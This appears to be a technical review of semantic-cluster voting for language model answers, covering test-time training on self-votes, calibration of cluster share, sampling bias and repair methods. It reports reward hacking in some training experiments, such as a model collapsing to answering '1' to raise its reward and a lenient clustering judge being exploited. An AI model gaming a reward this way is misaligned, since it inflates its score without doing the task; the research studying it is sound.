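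Training on almost any signal sometimes improves a model, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with preferred and rejected answers swapped. Nearly all the models then got worse than before training, which is good evidence that the similarity scores are informative. Cluster size alone was a weaker signal, and results dropped clearly when the researchers preferred an answer from the largest cluster over one from the smallest. Skipping the clustering step hurt Llama-1B, whose samples included many off-topic responses, but not Qwen-1.5B.

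### Does training entrench shared errors?

Voting at answering time leaves the model unchanged, but using the vote as a training reward makes the majority answer more likely next time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the model is rewarded for a false majority answer and not for right answers, so the false answer has a larger share in the next round. The paper also found that false majorities are much more common on harder questions.

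In two experiments with exact-match voting on maths, accuracy fell while reward or agreement among samples rose. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the fraction of questions whose answer was 1. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on its own votes on AIME25, a set of competition problems that it almost never solved. Agreement among its samples approached 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero.

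Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that wrong majorities are usually harmless because a model trains on many questions at once. Each question pushes the model's parameters in some direction. If the errors on 100 questions push in unrelated directions, their total is only about ten times the size of one error, while a push that all 100 questions share adds up to 100 times its size on one question. Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models, and majority votes gave the same average direction as reference answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

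The argument depends on the errors being unrelated. Flipping 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same fraction by a rule based on response length, applied to every question, ruined the direction. Answering "1" to everything is also a shared error. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble with common misconceptions and with questions that a model revisits many times. They measured Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that collapsed to answering "1", only at the start of training, so a good initial direction evidently doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

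Semantic clusters add a new source of shared error, because the same judge compares the answers to every question. If the judge tends to merge vague answers, they will earn a high reward on every question. Zhang and colleagues report that clustering with DeBERTa led to frequent reward hacking, in which the model raised its reward without improving its answers. Switching to the 1.5-billion-parameter judge solved the problem. Judge errors are more serious in training than in a single vote, because the model has thousands of chances to learn to exploit them.

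Several remedies limit which majority answers are rewarded. Zhang and colleagues skip questions whose entropy is very high or very low. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a positive reward only when one answer has a large share and a clear lead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method that monitors whether right answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. Requiring a strong majority removes noisy votes, but it would not remove a misconception shared by most samples. *Don't Peek at the Answer* instead keeps the reward from acting directly on the tokens of the final answer, so the model cannot raise its reward just by learning to repeat one answer.

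### The most common answer may be the blandest

In open-ended writing, the most common meaning may just be the most obvious one. If nine of ten story ideas involve a lost dog and the tenth is original, choosing from the largest cluster always gives a story about a lost dog. Picking the cluster's most central member also favors conventional responses, because an unusual detail makes a response less similar to the others. Ahmed and Elafifi raise a related concern that when reasonable people differ on a question, the rule always discards the minority view and the user never learns that it existed.

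The available scores don't support the claim that voting makes writing worse. In Ahmed and Elafifi's test, the chosen answers scored slightly higher than single answers, by 0.24 points out of 10 with 64 samples. Two people rated 100 of the open-ended answers without seeing the scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with its scores. But these ratings measure overall quality, so a competent, conventional answer can score well. To test for blandness, raters would have to compare the originality of the selected answer with that of a randomly chosen one, on prompts where the samples really differ.

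Voting removes little originality from the small models tested, because 97% of their samples already share a cluster. It could remove more from a model that gives varied answers, which is also where voting has the most to choose from. A better defense of voting is that users sometimes want the typical answer. A summary should contain the points that most summaries of the article include, and a translation should keep the meaning on which most attempts agree. For a story or a contested question, a program can use the same clusters to show one answer from each and let the user choose.

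## Whether cluster size shows how likely an answer is to be right

The clusters used to choose an answer also provide a confidence score for it, which is the share of samples that agree. Agreement tends to be higher for right answers, but that finding alone doesn't show that an answer given by nine of ten samples is about 90% likely to be right.

### Three signals from one clustering

A program can estimate confidence from the largest cluster's share, the number of clusters or the entropy, and these measures can give conflicting results. The last column of the table gives the chance that the winning meaning would win again in a vote among ten new samples if the shares were the model's exact probabilities.

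| Shares | Largest share | Clusters | Entropy (nats) | Same winner again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.67 | 73% |
| 0.6 and four of 0.1 | 0.6 | 5 | 1.23 | 95% |

The largest cluster's share of the answers is the same in both cases. Entropy and the number of clusters are higher in the second case, which indicates more uncertainty, although its largest cluster has a much safer lead because no other cluster is close in size. An answer with a safe lead can still be wrong, so only experiments can show which measure best predicts errors.

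The choice of measure seems to matter little for ranking answers by risk. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on factual questions with a single right answer. The fraction of samples that agreed with the answer had an AUROC of 0.802, and semantic entropy had 0.789. Li and Du's averages for entropy and for the number of clusters were also close to each other.

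However, good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. Halving every confidence in a calibrated score leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes the confidences too low. If a program reports 0.6 on every question and the model is right on 60% of them, the score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the questions into bins by confidence and compute

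ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |a_b − c_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N questions, with accuracy a_b and average confidence c_b. If 60 questions have an average share of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and 40 have an average share and an accuracy of 0.5, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Of the three signals, only the share can go into this formula directly, because an entropy of 0.67 nats is not a probability.

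### A definition of semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration for meanings with their function B, the one that labels each reply with a class. They call it a collapsing function because it collapses many strings into one class. Let P(c | x) be the total probability of the replies to question x that fall in class c, and let c* be the class with the highest total. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every confidence level q,

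Pr( B(x, y) = c* | P(c* | x) = q ) = q,

where y is the reference answer. Among questions whose most probable meaning has a probability of 0.7, that meaning must be right 70% of the time. The definition ignores the probabilities of the other meanings. Requiring those to be calibrated too would be so demanding that, with many possible meanings, researchers could not even measure it.

Calibration in this sense depends on B. If B put every reply that names a city in one class, the Canberra question would have a share of 1 and count as right. That would be perfect calibration, but it wouldn't show whether the replies named the right capital. The choice of B therefore needs justification. For trivia answers in full sentences, Nakkiran and colleagues had Qwen3-14B extract the short answers and told it never to correct a wrong reply. The same model then judged whether the short answers agreed, so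 that pairs such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would count as the same answer. For maths, they compared the extracted numbers or formulas directly.

### Why next-token training could produce it

A language model first learns to predict text by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln P(y | x) over the training text. If the model is miscalibrated, a simple adjustment can lower that loss. Suppose that whenever a model gives its most probable meaning a probability of 0.7, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string with that meaning by 6/7, and of every other string by 4/3, changes the split from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4. The loss rises by 0.154 nats on the 60% of questions where the most probable meaning is right and falls by 0.288 nats on the rest, an average fall of 0.023 nats.

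Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theory only partly supports this assumption.

Whether the adjustment is easy depends on how a model writes. It cannot rescale whole answers, only the probability of the next token. To make the change above, it must multiply each token's probability by

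1 + (r − 1)g

and rescale the results to sum to one. Here r is 9/14, the ratio of 6/7 to 4/3, and g is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will end up with the favourite meaning. If the favourite is Canberra, an opening "Canberra" has g = 1 and a factor of 0.64, and "Sydney" has g = 0 and a factor of 1. "It's" leaves the city open, so g is 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Canberra" becomes less likely, "Sydney" becomes more likely and "It's" stays the same.

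The model can do this only if it can estimate g from the first token on, which requires predicting its likely answer but not whether that answer is true. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, should therefore be calibrated when they answer at once, in a word or a sentence. They need not be calibrated when they reason first, because they often cannot predict the result of a long calculation. Models later trained on rewards or preferences need not be calibrated either, because that training optimises something other than the cross-entropy loss.

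### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4-era models). Each prompt included five worked examples, and each model gave 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

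Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The table shows a smoothed calibration error for two Qwen models on OpenMathInstruct.

| Version and style of answer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.947 | 0.951 |
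| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. These two figures may be based on atypical replies, because Qwen models often reasoned even when the prompt asked for one word, and the researchers discarded maths replies of more than about 15 characters in the short-answer condition. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences are large enough to support the prediction without these two figures.

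Base models that used chain of thought were underconfident on both maths sets. On GSM8K their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the sampled answers was well below 1. Instruction-tuned models that used chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. An answer with a share of 0.7 can therefore be almost certainly right on one set of problems and doubtful on another.

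In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The first two were both trained with the cross-entropy loss, which suggests that the training objective harms calibration more than learning to follow instructions does.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted the distribution well. Both prediction and calibration were poor for chain of thought and for the smallest model answering in sentences. A correlation over 15 cases from one model family does not prove the mechanism, but the theory predicted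 this pattern without using any right answers.

Among base models giving direct answers, more accurate ones were no better calibrated, which is encouraging for people who use small models. But the main result is of limited practical use, since most people use instruction-tuned models, often with reasoning.

### Small samples make a model look too certain

The definition uses the model's exact probabilities, but a program has only a sample of answers. In a small sample, the largest cluster's share is on average higher than the probability of its meaning, because the program picks whichever cluster is largest, and that depends partly on chance. If two meanings each have a probability of 0.5, the larger cluster's share averages 0.62 with ten sampled answers and 0.56 with 50.

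Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, remove this bias by splitting the samples. They use one part to choose the answer, then measure how often that answer appears in the other part. On average, this frequency equals the true probability that the model gives the chosen answer, which is 0.5 when there are two equally likely meanings.

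The held-out share has a different drawback. If two meanings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a vote over ten samples picks the less likely one 27% of the time. The held-out share then averages 0.55 and the ordinary share 0.65, on either side of the more likely meaning's probability of 0.6. For a user deciding whether to trust the returned answer, 0.55 is the better figure, because it allows for the chance that the vote picked the less likely meaning.

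For close votes, the average difference between the two shares is approximately

√(p/n) φ(Δ√(n/p)),

where Δ is the gap between the two most probable meanings, p is their combined probability, n is the number of samples used to choose, and φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). With ten samples this gives 0.126 for two equal meanings and 0.103 for 0.6 and 0.4, close to the exact 0.123 and 0.100. For 0.9 and 0.1 it gives only 0.005. Small samples therefore distort the share mainly on close questions, where a user most needs an accurate figure.

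Entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average, which also makes the model look more certain than it is. Two equally likely meanings have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but discrete semantic entropy over ten samples averages 0.64. The estimate falls when the samples split unevenly between meanings or miss one entirely. A meaning with a probability of 0.1, like Melbourne in the Canberra example, is absent from ten samples 35% of the time.

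McCabe and colleagues correct for missing meanings with the Good–Turing estimate, which turned the three meanings seen in the Canberra example into about 3.3. The samples thus cover an estimated C = 1 − f₁/n = 0.9 of the meanings, where f₁ is the number of meanings seen only once. The corrected entropy is

H = −Σᵢ Cpᵢ ln(Cpᵢ) / [1 − (1 − Cpᵢ)ⁿ].

Multiplying each share by C reserves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability Cpᵢ appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings extra weight, to account for similarly rare ones that the sample missed. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.33, 0.37 and 0.35, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

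The Good–Turing estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because its formula then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues use the spectral count in that case, and otherwise take the larger of the two estimates. They compared entropies from ten samples with semantic entropy from 100, using five models and four datasets. Their version had a lower squared error than the uncorrected entropy in all 20 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ. The 100-sample entropy also depends on automatic clusters, so the comparison measures only sampling error.

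Ten samples may be enough for many purposes. When Lamb and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 25 for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, AUROC hardly changed, and calibration improved little beyond about ten.

### Overconfidence in commercial models

Wang, Xiao and colleagues applied both versions of the share to five commercial models from early 2026, with 50 answers per question and GPT-5.4 as the judge. They used questions from SimpleQA, PopQA (little-known people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The table gives accuracy and the calibration error of the ordinary share.

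| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Error | Last Exam accuracy | Error | PopQA accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.20 | 10.1% | 0.47 | 39.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 50.5% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.18 | 15.1% | 0.54 | 50.8% | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 22.9% | 0.36 | 6.9% | 0.60 | 40.9% | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.52 | 5.3% | 0.69 | 38.9% | 0.48 |

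On SimpleQA, the largest cluster held 83.5% of Claude's answers on average, but only 48.2% of the returned answers were right. The held-out share lowered the calibration error in all 15 cases, but never by more than 0.02. Small samples therefore explain little of the error, and drawing more answers would not fix it because the models repeat wrong answers.

These benchmarks are deliberately hard, so the errors would probably be smaller on everyday questions. Still, the results show that a cluster's share of such a model's answers can't be treated as a probability without checking it first. They also fit the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that later training can break calibration, although nobody outside the companies can test the base versions to confirm this.

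In 12 of the 15 cases, the held-out share had a lower error than the confidence the models stated when asked. The clearest exceptions were for Claude. On SimpleQA, for example, its stated confidence had an error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for the held-out share. The researchers recorded 100% confidence whenever they could not parse a model's statement, which may have made stated confidence look worse than it was.

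### Shared misconceptions

A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 will answer "Sydney" in about nine samples out of ten, or 900 out of 1,000. TruthfulQA has many questions that draw such mistakes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on that benchmark with Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across all four models tested, two of which were small versions of the much older GPT-2. Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA as well, because they do not think its questions are typical of the training text. A model can also match what people write and still be wrong when many of them repeat a misconception.

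Classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 for the same four models. However, the answers came from the dataset, so the classifiers may do less well on answers that the models write themselves. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly to other datasets, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66.

### Questions with several right answers

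A cluster's share of the samples can also be far lower than the chance that its answer is right. Wang, Ni and colleagues give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 samples, 18 are right, but six say acetaminophen and 12 say ibuprofen, so acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3.

To measure the effect, they wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, such as a request to name one person who received a certain award within a range of years. Changing the range changes the number of right answers without changing the type of question. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

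| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Share agreeing with the answer | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

The average share was three points above accuracy for questions with one right answer and 26 points below it for questions with six. P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is true, changed much less because it applies to one answer at a time, but it was too high throughout. The average share fell more in larger models, probably because they can produce more of the right answers. Between one right answer and six, it fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by six for the 8-billion-parameter version.

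Ranking also gets worse when a set mixes these questions. The share's AUROC fell from 0.802 on questions with one right answer to 0.753 on a mixture of all four kinds, and semantic entropy's fell from 0.789 to 0.725. Better clustering cannot fix this, because acetaminophen and ibuprofen are different answers even when both are right.

### Ways to repair the score

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw token scores by a single number, τ, before converting them into probabilities. If two possible one-token answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, τ = 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. Lamb and colleagues chose τ by minimising a loss on the answer tokens for questions with known answers, then sampled and clustered as usual.

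The experiments used three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Calibration improved on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the unadjusted models were poorly calibrated. On SQuAD, when the passage was provided, calibration was already good and the main gain was in ranking. The table gives the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B when the program returns an answer from the largest cluster.

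| Temperature | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the 2024 experiments | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.569 |
| 0.5, as in the 2023 experiments | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
| Tuned | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

Lamb and colleagues also tried two more flexible methods, one that picks a separate temperature for each token and one that rescales each vocabulary item. Both were less reliable than a single temperature. The researchers argue that flexible methods fit filler words, which carry little meaning, while a single temperature has to suit whole answers.

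A single temperature can't separate a misconception from a fact. If the model gives both a probability of 0.9, τ = 2 lowers both to 0.75. A single temperature also can't correct errors in opposite directions. Any τ that lowers an inflated share on a misconception would also lower the share on questions with several right answers, where it is already too low. Converting shares to accuracies with a table learned from labelled questions would have a similar problem, because calibration error varies between benchmarks. GPT-5.4's was 0.20 on SimpleQA and 0.47 on Humanity's Last Exam.

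For questions with several right answers, Wang, Ni and colleagues add up the raw token probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of taking the share of one cluster. If a model alternates between two drugs with a probability of 0.45 each, the total is 0.9. If its answers are spread over hundreds of names, each sampled name has a tiny probability and the total stays low. On the mixture of all four kinds of question, this score had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for the share. On questions with one right answer, the two did about equally well.

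That gain is small, and the sum can be high even when the model is split between conflicting answers. A model that gives Canberra and Sydney 0.45 each also gets a total of 0.9, though only one of them is right. The method also needs token probabilities. The researchers tested only whether it ranks answers well, so the sum may not work as a probability.

Another repair is to have the model choose among its own clusters, as in the multiple-choice method of Cao and colleagues. The model could then pick a right answer that only a few samples gave. That method ranked answers well in their tests, but a related one did worse in the experiments of Wang, Ni and colleagues. When Llama-3.1-70B was shown several candidate answers before judging whether its own was true, the AUROC was 0.760 on questions with one right answer, compared with 0.802 for cluster share. A model that wrongly gives Sydney as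 the capital of Australia may also well choose Sydney again from the list.

### One clustering error can spoil both the answer and its score

If a program takes both its answer and its confidence from the same clusters, it has no independent check on either, and a single clustering error can produce a wrong answer and raise the confidence in it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra four times, Sydney three times and Melbourne three times. With correct clusters, the program returns Canberra with a confidence of 0.4. If the judge wrongly merges Sydney with Melbourne, the program returns one of those cities with a confidence of 0.6.

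False splits are less misleading than false merges. They can also change which cluster is largest, but they never enlarge a cluster, so they don't raise confidence in a wrong answer. Picking the largest cluster therefore tends to select clusters with false merges, the more dangerous error, because merging makes them larger.

Holding out samples does not help, because the same judge would make the same wrong merges in those too. A different judge could regroup the samples before the program reports a cluster's share of them, which would catch mistakes that only one of the judges makes.

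A lenient judge can also distort measurements of calibration, because it may both enlarge the winning cluster and accept a wrong answer as matching the reference. The winning cluster's share of the answers and the measured accuracy then rise together, so the calibration error stays low even though the program returns wrong answers. Studies should have people mark a sample of the answers without seeing the clusters.

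### What would settle how far to trust a share

The most informative experiment would compare the base version of a current model with each later stage of its training, on the same questions, with reasoning on and off. Only developers who have all these versions can run it. The questions should come from ordinary use as well as hard benchmarks, and people should label in advance whether each question has one right answer or several and whether it invites a common misconception.

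For each question, researchers would draw at least 50 answers, compute the held-out share, and have people correct the clusters. They would then report accuracy at each level of the share, separately for each type of question. In an overall average, overconfidence on misconceptions could cancel out underconfidence on questions with several right answers. Checking whether answers with a share of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, to within three percentage points, takes about 385 questions of each type at that level.

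If accuracy matched a cluster's share of the samples for every type of question, users could read the share as the probability that the answer is right. If the gap between accuracy and share varied by question type but was stable within each type, a developer could correct the share wherever a program can tell the types apart. If wrong answers to ordinary questions had shares as high as right ones, as they nearly do on TruthfulQA, no correction to the share could separate them. A program would then need evidence from outside the samples, such as a search or a second model.
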